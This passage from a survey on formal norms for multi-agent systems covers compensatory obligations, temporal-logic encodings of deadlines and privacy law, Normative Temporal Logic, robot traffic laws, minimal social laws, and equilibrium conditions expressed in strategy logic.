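Governatori distinguishes a narrower class, compensatory obligations, which apply only after an actual violation. Fulfilling them makes the situation legal again, though less than ideal. The distinction matters when the triggering act is sometimes lawful. For example, if a rule requires anyone who collects personal data illegally to destroy it, writing the rule as "if you collect the data, destroy it" would also apply it to someone who collected the data under a court order.

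### Achievement, maintenance and deadlines

An obligation to maintain something requires it at every moment while the obligation applies. For example, someone who must stay in quarantine until a negative test violates the obligation by leaving even once. An obligation to achieve something requires it at least once while the obligation applies, so someone who must report the quarantine before the test violates the obligation only when the time for reporting runs out without a report.

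In work on multi-agent systems, a common format for such rules is the conditional norm. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines it as a condition c that brings the norm into force, a state of affairs z that is either obligatory or forbidden, and a deadline d. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds a sanction. LTL can express when a run violates such a norm. Apart from details about what happens exactly at the deadline, the formulae are:

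- for an obligation, F(c ∧ (¬z U (d ∧ ¬z))), so the deadline arrives and z has not happened;
- for a prohibition, F(c ∧ (¬d U (z ∧ ¬d))), so z happens before the deadline.

If c is borrowing a library book, z is returning it and d is the due date, the obligation formula is true of exactly the runs in which a borrower still has the book on the due date. If the due date never comes, nobody can violate the obligation. A program can check a completed finite run against either formula in time proportional to its length.

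The interaction between deadlines and breaches is more difficult. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of pandemic rules. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report the quarantine before testing negative. Anyone who is breaking quarantine is forbidden to report being in it and must pay a fine by the end of the month.

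Suppose Ann tests positive at home on day 1, goes out on day 3 and tests negative on day 5. She breaks the quarantine rule on day 3 and owes a fine, but the rule applies again on day 4. An LTL formula such as "in quarantine until the negative test", judged from day 1, is false whether or not she goes back into quarantine on day 4. Soldà and colleagues therefore generate a fresh obligation at each step until the deadline arrives or another rule cancels it, for example because the lockdown has ended. This also lets them count breaches. If the duty were a single obligation with a temporal formula inside it, a duty to pay by January would imply a duty to pay by February, by March and so on, and someone who paid on time would have fulfilled any number of duties that nobody had imposed.

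Suppose that Ann has still not reported by day 5 and is out again that day. She is obliged to report because it is her last chance, but also forbidden to report because she is breaking quarantine. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction. Soldà and colleagues allow the two duties to coexist as long as the record shows whether she reported, since she has then violated one and fulfilled the other. The same relaxation also handles the gentle murder paradox.

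*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an obligation by the violation that will occur at the deadline if the agent has not acted. Under this definition, two obligations with different deadlines cannot hold at the same time.

### A privacy law in linear temporal logic

Since LTL can describe when an agent violates a conditional norm, it might seem that it can represent norms in general. Governatori argues that this may be wrong, using a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. The Act has three sections:

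1. Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day, and the next day it destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal information but does not make it permitted, so the ban on collecting medical information still applies and the company has broken it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

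His argument that LTL gives the wrong answer has five premises:

- A system complies with a set of norms if the formulae for the norms are true in all its states.
- A prohibition is an obligation to maintain the opposite, so "A is forbidden" becomes G ¬A.
- Permission is the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A.
- A permission that creates an exception overrides the prohibition, so the prohibition needs the condition that the exception does not apply.
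- A violation that someone has compensated for still counts as legal.

The last premise needs a special operator. The obvious formula for "if A is forbidden and happens anyway, then B must follow" begins with G ¬A ∧ A, which can never be true, because G ¬A already excludes A at the present moment. If "forbidden" means "never happens", a forbidden act cannot happen. Governatori therefore defines ¬A ⊗ B to be true if A never happens from now on, or if A happens at some point and B happens then or later. The Act becomes:

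- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
- N4: F A → F D

All four formulae are true in every state of the company's run. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 because there is never a court order. N3 is true up to the day of the collection because A happens, which makes its condition false. It remains true afterwards because neither A nor D happens again. N4 is true because D happens on the same day as A. The formulae therefore classify an illegal run as compliant. Governatori and Hashmi (2015) make a similar argument in *No Time for Compliance* against software that uses temporal logic to check business processes.

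### A reply, and what remains of the argument

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that the fault lies in N1 to N4. "A is permitted" does not mean that A will eventually happen, and N3 drops the ban on collecting medical information as soon as someone collects personal information, lawfully or not. They do not translate the Act clause by clause. Instead, they write one LTL formula for each possible legal status of a run:

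- fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D));
- weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D);
- violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))).

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. A run that is not violating satisfies the negation of the formula for violating runs, which is equivalent to G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B), meaning that without a court order, nobody collects medical information and any collection of personal information is eventually followed by destruction. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains an unauthorised collection of personal information and fully compliant if it does not. The company's run is violating because D happens on a day without a court order.

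Other runs show how badly N1 to N4 fit the Act.

| Run | Status under the Act | N1 to N4 | Formulae of Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order; nothing collected | compliant | all true | fully compliant |
| No order; both kinds collected, personal information then destroyed | illegal | all true | violating |
| No order; only personal information collected, then destroyed | compliant, with a breach made good | N4 false | weakly compliant |
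| Order in force every day; nothing collected | compliant | N2 false | fully compliant |
| Order in force on day 2 only; both kinds collected that day and kept | compliant | N1 false | fully compliant |

In the third run, the company fails N4 because it did not collect medical information. In the fourth, it fails N2 because it did not use its permission. In the last, it fails N1 because there was no order on day 1, so a lawful collection on day 2 counts as one that needs compensation. These errors support Alechina and colleagues' diagnosis. The example shows that one translation fails, which Governatori himself accepts, and the three formulae show that LTL can separate the legal runs from the illegal ones. The formulae still simplify the Act in one respect, because F B sets no time limit for the destruction, and Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would have one.

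Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that someone could work out which runs are legal and then write formulae for them, but objects that a human would already have done the legal reasoning. This is true of the three formulae. Section 3 of the Act bans the collection of medical information unless the collection of personal information is permitted, and section 1 permits collecting personal information only with a court order. Alechina and colleagues combined these two facts themselves to get the condition ¬C → ¬D. If the legislature added written consent as a second exception to section 1, section 3 would adjust automatically, because it refers to permission. But somebody would have to notice that the new exception also affects medical information and then rewrite all three formulae.

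He also objects that checking a system against such formulae is uninformative, because the system is bound to pass. That would be true if the formulae came from the system itself, but Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the Act, so a company's software could well fail to satisfy them.

His remaining point is that LTL has no operator for permission. If prohibition is G ¬A and permission is its dual, permission has to be F A, and the table shows the problem this causes. The three formulae avoid it by not representing permission at all. That is enough for an auditor with a record of the run, but less useful to an agent that needs to know whether it may collect medical information now, or to a legislator who wants to write "if A is permitted, so is D".

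The system of Soldà and colleagues has operators for obligation, prohibition and explicit permission, and its rules can have exceptions. A restricted version, which still covers all their examples, translates into LTL with only a polynomial increase in size. This suggests a division of labour in which legislators write rules with deontic operators and a program does much of the reasoning that Governatori says a human has to do before LTL is of any use. Without the restrictions, deciding whether a set of rules is satisfiable goes from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, so it may require exponential memory. So far, the system handles only a single agent.

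### Normative Temporal Logic

Whether an agent may do something depends on which runs are open to it, so permission fits more naturally in a branching-time logic such as CTL than in LTL. Normative Temporal Logic (NTL), which Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues introduced in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, generalises CTL for this purpose. It starts from a model with a set of states and a set R of possible transitions between them. A normative system η is a subset of R, the illegal transitions, chosen so that every state still has at least one legal transition. A run complies with η if it contains no transition in η. NTL replaces CTL's quantifiers "on every run" and "on some run" with two deontic ones:

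- O_η φ is true in a state if φ is true of every run from that state that complies with η;
- P_η φ is true in a state if φ is true of at least one such run.

As in CTL, φ begins with a temporal operator. If η is empty, every run complies, so O_η and P_η are the CTL quantifiers A and E. Because every state must have a legal transition, at least one run from each state complies with η, so O_η φ implies P_η φ. Standard deontic logic gets the same implication by requiring the set of acceptable worlds to be non-empty.

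The passage with four states, in which each robot chooses at every step whether to be inside or outside next, has 16 transitions. Let η contain the four that end with both robots inside. Each state then has three legal transitions. If both robots start outside:

- AG ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is false, because the robots are able to collide;
- O_η G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is true, because they cannot collide legally;
- P_η F in₁ is true and O_η F in₁ is false, because robot 1 may go in but does not have to.

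The model thus represents what the robots can do and what they may do separately, and an unused permission counts against nobody.

NTL also avoids the error in N3. Suppose η contains every transition in which the company collects either kind of information without a court order. Section 3 of the Privacy Act then corresponds to

AG(O_η X ¬A → O_η X ¬D),

or "whenever collecting personal information next is forbidden, so is collecting medical information next". An actual illegal collection does not make the condition O_η X ¬A false, because that condition depends only on legal runs. The formula can also expose a mistake in η. If the designer had forgotten to include the transitions that collect only medical information, it would be false in any state where the company had no order and could make such a transition.

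The definition does not account for compensation. A run with one illegal transition does not comply with η, however it continues. If the robots start outside, the formula O_η G((in₁ ∧ in₂) → φ) is true for any φ, because no legal run contains a collision. The rewritten rule about Ann's apology is empty in the same way. A designer can state what must happen after a collision by using A as the outer quantifier. For instance, AG((in₁ ∧ in₂) → O_η X ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)) requires robots that have collided to separate at the next step. But this works only if the state shows that a breach has occurred. It also gives a run in which the robots collide and promptly separate the same status as one in which they stay put, since neither complies with η.

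Counting compensated breaches as legal would bring back the Privacy Act paradox. Suppose the designer changes η so that the company may collect personal information without an order, provided it destroys the information at the next step. The company then collects the information on at least one legal run, so O_η X ¬A is false, and the formula for section 3 no longer requires a ban on collecting medical information. Governatori conjectured that something like this happens in any logic that counts an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one "somehow legal" state. The designer could avoid the problem by using two normative systems, a strict one to define what is permitted and a lenient one to define which breaches the company has compensated for. NTL allows both in the same formula, but it cannot express that the duties in the lenient system are compensation for breaking the strict one.

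The lenient system also needs a deadline for destroying the information. A set of illegal transitions can express only safety properties, because a run that breaks the rules does so at a definite step. "Destroy the information eventually" is a liveness property. If every step on which the company delays is legal, the company can legally delay forever, and making any of those steps illegal in effect sets a deadline.

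The complexity of model checking depends on how the designer presents the problem, and ranges from P-complete in the easiest case to at least exponential in the hardest. It is higher if the model is given in a compressed symbolic form instead of as a list of states, or if the formula names a normative system without specifying which transitions it contains.

Like the exclusion rule, η does not identify which robot is at fault when both enter together. It also does not ensure that the robots obey it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, start from the observation that in any real system some agents may not comply, even when it would be in their interest. The formula O_η G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is true in the passage whether or not the robots ever follow η, because it depends only on the runs in which they do.

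## Why a constraint need not forbid anything harmful

Most of the rules so far exist to prevent something bad, such as a collision in the passage or the illegal collection of medical data. Chatterji and Acar's broader definition of safe learning allows any set of formal specifications, which apply both during training and afterwards. They say these specifications need not concern harm and may instead describe "normative or desirable behavior". In earlier work on shields, which are components that block some of an agent's actions or make them less likely, "safe" informally described an agent that avoids actions that might lead to harm. Chatterji and Acar prefer to call an agent safe if it behaves as people want it to.

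Their remark about desirable behaviour could support four different claims:

- The behaviour that a constraint rules out may be harmless.
- A constraint can require something as well as forbid something.
- A constraint may cost the agents nothing, or even leave them better off.
- A constraint can leave the agents room to choose.

A constraint can have one of these features without the others. For example, a rule that makes every robot follow one fixed route forbids many harmless movements but leaves no choice.

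### Harmless acts and required acts

The simplest shield in Chatterji and Acar's Stag Hunt experiments has one rule, which classifies taking a hare as unsafe. Taking a hare is hardly harmful in the everyday sense, since two agents who both do it earn 2 each. But it leaves the partner worse off than hunting the stag would. A partner who hunts the stag gets −1 instead of 5, and one who takes a hare gets 2 instead of 3. Whether the rule forbids harm therefore depends on the baseline used to judge the outcome.

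A clearer example is a traffic rule that robots must keep to the right of a path. The rule forbids moving on the left, which is harmless if every robot does it, and a rule to keep left would work equally well. The designer only needs to prevent some robots from keeping left while others keep right.

The same constraint can be worded as a ban or as a requirement. When an agent has only two actions, "never take a hare" and "always hunt the stag" are the same constraint, because they allow exactly the same runs. With five actions, requiring one is the same as forbidding the other four. In the grid version of the Stag Hunt, Chatterji and Acar's stricter shield has three rules, all written as bans, that together amount to instructions for hunting a stag. They class it as unsafe to fail to move towards a stag that is far away, to fail to wait beside the stag while the partner is elsewhere, or to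 fail to attack once both agents are beside it.

A more informative test is whether an agent can comply by doing nothing. A robot can obey "do not enter while the other robot is inside" by staying outside the passage forever. The last of the three hunting rules has the form of a ban but requires action, because an agent breaks it by standing still beside the stag when its partner is also there.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a fixed list of forbidden actions for each state. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2016) describes a producer that can supply one customer at a time and two customers who keep placing new orders. The designer wants every order to be filled eventually. When both customers are waiting, a norm that depends only on the current state can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. Under either ban, one customer never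 gets anything. Without a ban, the producer may still serve the same customer every time. A norm with memory can, for example, track whose turn it is or place the orders in a queue. It then forbids serving the wrong customer at each step, which ensures that both eventually get served.

### Restricting one agent and restricting several

Suppose that a single agent acts in a fixed environment. Let Π be the set of policies available to it, C the subset that satisfies a constraint, and J(π) the expected return of policy π. Then

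max J(π) over π in C ≤ max J(π) over π in Π,

because every policy in C was already available without the constraint. The two sides are equal if at least one of the best policies satisfies the constraint. A constraint can therefore cost a lone agent nothing, but it can never raise the best return the agent could achieve. It may still help in practice, since a learning algorithm often fails to find the best policy and a constraint can steer it away from bad ones.

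With several agents, the payoff uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) also depends on the other agents' strategies. The inequality still holds for agent i as long as those strategies stay the same. But a constraint can change them, either because it binds the other agents too or because they respond to what agent i can no longer do.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. Each of two agents can cooperate or defect. An agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. The public goods game with two agents, two coins each and f = 1.5 is an example in which contributing is cooperation, keeping the coins is defection, and the payoffs for these four outcomes are 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5.

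The next table compares this game with the Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag counts as cooperation. It lists Ann's payoff before Ben's. An unrestricted agent does what is best for itself given what the other does. In the Stag Hunt, the two start from the equilibrium in which both take hares.

| Who has to cooperate | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann only | 5, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
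| Ann and Ben | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, restricting Ann is enough to help both agents. Once Ben knows that Ann will hunt the stag, his best choice is to join her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben responds to Ann's restriction by keeping his coins, so Ann ends up with less than before. If the constraint binds both, each gains 1.

Each would still gain another 0.5 if it alone broke the rule. A law can therefore benefit everyone even though nobody wants to obey it. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, connects laws that are stable among self-interested agents with a form of equilibrium, a connection covered in the next section.

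A restriction can also help only the other agent. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) reports an experiment in which two learning agents played Rock-Paper-Scissors and one of them had to play paper exactly half the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the restricted player's best strategy is to play rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6. The opponent's options are then worth:

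- scissors: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6;
- paper: 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6;
- rock: 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3.

The opponent earns 1/6 a round by playing scissors or paper, compared with 0 in the unrestricted game. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the restricted player loses 1/6 a round. Whether a constraint lowers a player's payoff depends on the game and on whom it binds.

### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for constraints that would let robots programmed by different people work side by side. One of their examples was a plan for about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could anticipate every interaction, and robots that negotiated whenever their paths crossed might have to do so at almost every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed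 a social law, a restriction that all the programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

Each robot gives up some options but can rely more on those that remain. Without traffic rules, a left turn at a junction may end in a completed turn or a collision. If all vehicles follow suitable rules, only the completed turn is possible. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the possible results of an action depend on the law in force, and a stricter law can remove possible results but never add any.

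They tested the idea on a square grid with n rows and n columns, where n is even. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring position or stay where it is. Robots collide if they occupy the same position. Each robot must reach targets that it receives at unpredictable times. A normal move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1. Standing still uses time but no energy.

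Their Traffic Law 1 makes all the robots move constantly around a single loop. They go up the rightmost column, left along the top row, down one row, right along that row as far as the second column from the right, down again, and so on until they return to the rightmost column along the bottom row. The loop passes through every position exactly once. The robots all move at the same speed, so the distances between them along the loop never change and they cannot collide, even without sensors.

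The law is inefficient, however. The loop has n² positions, so on a 10-by-10 grid a robot may need 99 steps to reach the position it has just left. The law also dictates every move, which leaves nothing for the robots' programmers to plan.

Traffic Law 2 assumes that each robot can detect others in the neighbouring positions, including diagonal ones. With m robots, it works as follows:

1. A coarse grid of streets divides the area into blocks of 2m by 2m positions.
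2. The streets are one-way. Robots move right on odd-numbered rows of the coarse grid and left on even ones, and down on odd-numbered columns and up on even ones.
3. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
4. Before it enters a block, a robot may turn between rows and columns only k times, where k is a small constant.
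5. A robot enters a block at the left end of its lowest internal row and moves right. When it reaches the end of the row or finds another robot directly in front, it stops and waits for 2n + ckm time units. After finishing the row if necessary, it crosses the block to a fixed point in exactly 4m − 2 steps, keeping off the streets and the exit lane. It then leaves by that lane.
6. A robot may stop only if the robot in front is not moving or the law requires it to stop.
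7. The places where robots return from a block to the streets count as junctions, with the same rules of priority.

Most of this resembles ordinary road traffic, but the fifth rule, which prevents collisions inside the blocks, is unusual. Every crossing takes the same number of steps, so a robot that enters a block first always stays closer to the far side than one that enters later. The robots can still choose their routes across the block and the order in which they visit their targets.

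Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that robots that follow Traffic Law 2 never collide. They also prove a bound on delays when there are few robots relative to n, the width of the grid. A robot that could reach a target in t steps on its own has a plan under the law that takes at most t + 2n time units, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. For a target 1,000 steps away on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, that is roughly 3,000 time units, whereas Traffic Law 1 could require almost a million. For distant targets, the robot uses hardly more energy than it would on its own, because it can switch off its engine while it waits.

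If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the long wait in the fifth rule. A journey then takes about ct time units instead of t, which is only about 50% longer if c = 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate quickly and easily might matter more than giving them sophisticated communication.

Even Traffic Law 2 would only hinder a robot alone on the grid, as the argument about lone agents implies. The law is worthwhile only because other robots are there and follow it too. The proofs assume that every robot obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what would happen if some did not.

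### Useful laws

A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but it would also stop robots from reaching their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in every state where φ is true. The designer selects focal states, which are the states agents may want to reach. They call a law useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a legal plan that is certain to reach the second as long as the other agents also obey the law.

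Under this definition, the designer must restrict agents enough to keep them out of each other's way, but not so much that they lack the actions they need. Both traffic laws are useful, while the law against all movement is not.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. The proof shows how forbidding one action can make another possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz start from a standard logic puzzle, which is to make a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" all true at once. They represent it as a row of states, one for each clause, that an agent must cross. In each state, the agent can move forward by performing an action that corresponds to one part of the clause, but the action "x" works only if the law forbids the action "not x". A law that lets the agent reach the end therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and no known algorithm solves all such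 puzzles efficiently.

Shoham and Tennenholtz do not consider this result entirely negative, since a designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes easier for agents with a modular structure, such as a robot whose state consists of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. If there are few such components, each with few possible values, and few laws affect each one, an algorithm can find a useful law in polynomial time.

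Later work allowed other objectives. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2012) represents a law as a set of forbidden transitions, like the normative systems of the last section, and allows the designer's objective to be any CTL formula. The paper notes that the purpose of a law is typically to prevent a destructive interaction or to facilitate a positive one. Deciding whether a law can achieve a given objective is again NP-complete. If norms can have memory, as in the example of the producer, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that some versions of the problem are harder still.

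### Minimal laws

Often more than one law is useful. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, proposed choosing one that restricts the agents as little as possible, so that they have more freedom to change their behaviour when their goals or abilities change. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law allows everything it allows and something more.

Their longer article, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000), illustrates the idea with robots on a circular track. At each step, a robot can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay put, and it can see two stations in each direction. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise is useful, since robots never collide and can reach any station, but it is needlessly strict. The following law is also useful, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that it is minimal. "Behind" means in the anticlockwise direction.

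| Stations behind the robot | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| The nearest one is occupied | move clockwise |
| The nearest one is free, but the next is occupied | move clockwise or stay |
| Both are free | move clockwise, stay or move anticlockwise |

A robot must move on if another is directly behind it, so the one behind can safely do anything allowed in its own situation. A robot cannot back up if another is two stations behind it, so the two cannot meet in the station between them. Every robot may always move clockwise, so it can still reach any station.

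On the square grid, a law can leave robots many choices even if they have no sensors. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe one in which robots start at different positions on the edge. They move right along the bottom row, left along the top row and down the leftmost column. They must go up at the bottom right corner and in the second column from the left. Everywhere else they may go left or up.

A robot crossing an n-by-n grid from the bottom right corner to the top left moves only left or up, so every route takes 2n − 2 steps. Two robots that set out at different times are always at different distances from their starting corner, so they cannot collide. On a 10-by-10 grid, each robot has 12,870 possible routes across, completes a lap in 36 steps, and can pass through any given position on its next lap. Traffic Law 1 allows only one route on the same grid, with a lap of 100 steps. Fitoussi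 and Tennenholtz prove that the more permissive law is minimal.

A law that gives agents more freedom can require them to have better sensors. On the circular track, robots need no sensors to move clockwise all the time, but they must be able to see two stations behind them to follow the minimal law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as another criterion, where a law is simpler if it requires agents to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. For example, a driver with faulty headlamps might do better with a ban on overtaking than with a rule that allows it when the opposite lane is clear. No law for the circular track is both simple and minimal, although the one for the grid is both.

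Minimal laws are also hard to find. Even deciding whether a useful law would remain useful without one particular ban is NP-hard. However, when the law only has to protect one fixed plan for each agent, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give an efficient algorithm that forbids an action only if it could force the other agent off its plan.

Ågotnes and colleagues suggest a different criterion, changing existing behaviour as little as possible, because people may accept such a law more readily. The simplest measure of change is the number of transitions the law forbids, but it can be misleading. In one example, an administrator can lend a laptop to a director or to any of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. If the formulae mention only whether the laptop is at its base, with the director or with some teacher, a ban on lending it directly to one particular teacher changes no formula's truth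 value, but it still counts as one forbidden transition. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also consider counting transitions in a smaller model that merges states the formulae cannot distinguish.

Chatterji and Acar's shields for the grid version of the Stag Hunt also differ in how much freedom they leave. The weaker one restricts agents only when both are next to the stag. Even the stricter one, for example, lets an agent go either up or left if the stag is far away towards the upper left. Chatterji and Acar suggest the weaker kind when a designer does not know the best behaviour and wants the agents to discover more of it themselves.

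### Norms from data and from language models

A designer may know what the system should achieve without knowing which actions to restrict. For instance, a traffic authority wants to avoid collisions, but no single driver can guarantee this, so the authority needs norms about things drivers control. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* proposes deriving such norms from records of past behaviour. Someone labels each recorded run as good or bad, and an algorithm looks for a conditional norm that every bad run violates and no good run does. If every recorded collision happened at high speed, the algorithm might produce a ban on driving fast.

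Such a norm can forbid harmless acts, because many fast journeys end without an accident. If the data include one of these journeys labelled "good", a simple ban on speed no longer fits, and the algorithm has to find a narrower condition. If the data include none, the ban fits perfectly and may be stricter than necessary. According to the paper, a poorly designed norm can achieve its objective while unnecessarily restricting the agents' autonomy.

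Finding a suitable prohibition or obligation is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit, which a designer might prefer if users have already accepted the norm. Sometimes no conditional norm fits. Suppose a good run passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and a bad run is the same except that it stays in s₁ for one extra step. No conditional norm can separate the two runs, because such a norm cannot count steps.

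Other methods create norms while the system is running. One is IRON, which, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), produces norms that do not conflict and are both effective and necessary for coordination. Its aim is to avoid over-regulation, which is similar to the aim of minimality.

Language models can also draft norms. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model turn a "management goal" into a norm for a society of artificial agents. The norm must have a clear trigger, an obligation or prohibition (or both), and ways to enforce it and to appeal. The prompt lists actions the norm should require as well as actions it should prevent, so required behaviour is an ordinary part of the task.

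### When compliance makes everyone poorer

A constraint that benefits everyone in one situation can harm everyone in another. Suppose a designer requires each agent in the public goods game to contribute its two coins, but f is now 0.5. The pot of four coins shrinks to two, and each agent gets one back, whereas without the rule each would have kept two.

| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
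| **Contribute** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Keep** | 2.5 | 2 |

Keeping the coins is better for each agent whatever the other does, and it is also best for the two together, so the rule has no conflict between private and common interests to resolve. Contributions benefit the group only when f is above 1. Chatterji and Acar likewise found that, in a five-player game with an average f of 0.5, the mean reward fell as they made more agents contribute.

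A conditional rule avoids this problem, for example by requiring agents to contribute when f is above 1 and keep their coins otherwise. In the extended game, with a mean f of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, each agent would earn about 2.40 a round on average under this rule, compared with 2 if none ever contributed and about 2.19 if each did what was best for itself in every round. The objection therefore applies only to careless constraints, but to write a careful one, a designer has to know when cooperation is worthwhile.

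In the shielding literature, the two agents who lose half their coins count as "safe" because they satisfy the specification perfectly. The term is awkward because safety ordinarily means protection from harm, and temporal logic already uses the word in another technical sense. A reader could easily take a high safety score to mean that nothing bad happened.

Chatterji and Acar say they use "safety" for any goal of satisfying constraints. One argument for this is that the calculations are the same whatever the rule is about. But in their Stag Hunt results they call the probability of satisfying the rule against hares "cooperation", and they use "safety" for the equivalent probability in a game where two agents take turns to continue or stop. "Cooperation" is the more informative label. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz avoid the ambiguity by separating goals from laws. In their example, a law requires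 agents to move clockwise in order to achieve the safety goal of avoiding collisions.

### Who decides what is desirable?

If constraints do not have to prevent harm, someone has to decide what they should promote, because the methods themselves don't determine this. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the designer selects the focal states, and in Ågotnes and colleagues' version the designer writes a formula. In data-driven synthesis, someone has to label the runs, and the language model starts from a management goal in its prompt. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that handwritten constraints may be biased or incomplete.

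Formal methods can still expose some bad decisions. A designer can check whether any law achieves all the stated goals, and whether a proposed law is stricter than those goals require. But both checks depend on the stated goals. If a designer forgets to include a robot's charging station among the focal states, a law that makes the station unreachable can still count as useful, and even minimal.

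Laws that achieve the same goals may also differ in which agents they favour. Keeping right and keeping left are equally good for everyone, but giving robot 1 priority in the passage favours robot 1. Shoham and Tennenholtz's model applies the same law to all agents, which rules out this kind of favouritism but not every advantage. Traffic Law 2, for example, gives priority to robots on columns when two robots arrive at a junction together. Choosing the law that changes least does not guarantee fairness either, because it keeps as much of the existing arrangement as possible, including any unfairness.

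## Equilibrium conditions as constraints

In the public goods game with f = 1.5, a rule that both agents must contribute raises each payoff from 2 to 3, but either agent could then get 3.5 by breaking the rule alone. A designer who cannot watch the agents all the time may want a further guarantee, that no agent has a reason to leave the prescribed behaviour. That guarantee is an equilibrium condition. Such conditions enter specifications in three ways:

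- The agents must play a particular equilibrium, such as the one in which both always hunt the stag.
- Compliance with a norm must be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by being the only one to break it.
- A temporal formula must be true in some equilibrium of the system, or in every one. Here the equilibrium is an assumption about how the agents will behave, and the formula is the requirement.

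### Why a run cannot establish an equilibrium

Suppose Ann and Ben play the public goods game forever with f = 1.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.5, and both contribute in every round. At least two pairs of strategies produce this run. Ann and Ben may both contribute unconditionally, or each may contribute until somebody keeps their coins and then keep their own forever.

Ann's total from contributing is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. If Ben contributes unconditionally, she can get 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 7 by always keeping her coins, so the unconditional strategies are not an equilibrium. If Ben's contributions are conditional, keeping her coins gets her 3.5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5.5. She does better to contribute, and so does Ben, so the conditional strategies are an equilibrium. The same holds for any γ of at least 1/3. Nobody could distinguish the two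 cases even from a complete record of the infinite run, because they differ only in how each agent would have responded if the other had kept their coins, which never happens.

A record of the agents' choices can sometimes show that they are not playing the specified equilibrium. If that equilibrium is for both agents always to hunt the stag, a single choice of hare rules it out. No finite record can rule out the 60/40 equilibrium, because that mix can produce any sequence of choices, but a long record with very few stag choices would make it implausible.

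When a designer names an equilibrium in pure strategies, the agents' instructions can be written as an ordinary temporal formula. In a stag hunt, "both always hunt the stag" is G(stag₁ ∧ stag₂), which a monitor can check round by round. Because this is an equilibrium, there is also reason to expect the agents to follow it. The designer has to name the equilibrium because "play an equilibrium" also allows both agents to hunt hares forever.

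### Strategy logic

ATL is not expressive enough to define a Nash equilibrium. It can require a strategy that works whatever the other agents do, whereas the definition of equilibrium holds the others' strategies fixed and varies one. Strategy logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced in 2007, has variables that stand for strategies. Let (x, y)φ mean that φ is true of the run that results when agent 1 uses strategy x and agent 2 uses y. If the agents' goals are the temporal formulae φ₁ and φ₂, an equilibrium exists if

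∃x ∃y [∀x′ ((x′, y)φ₁ → (x, y)φ₁) ∧ ∀y′ ((x, y′)φ₂ → (x, y)φ₂)].

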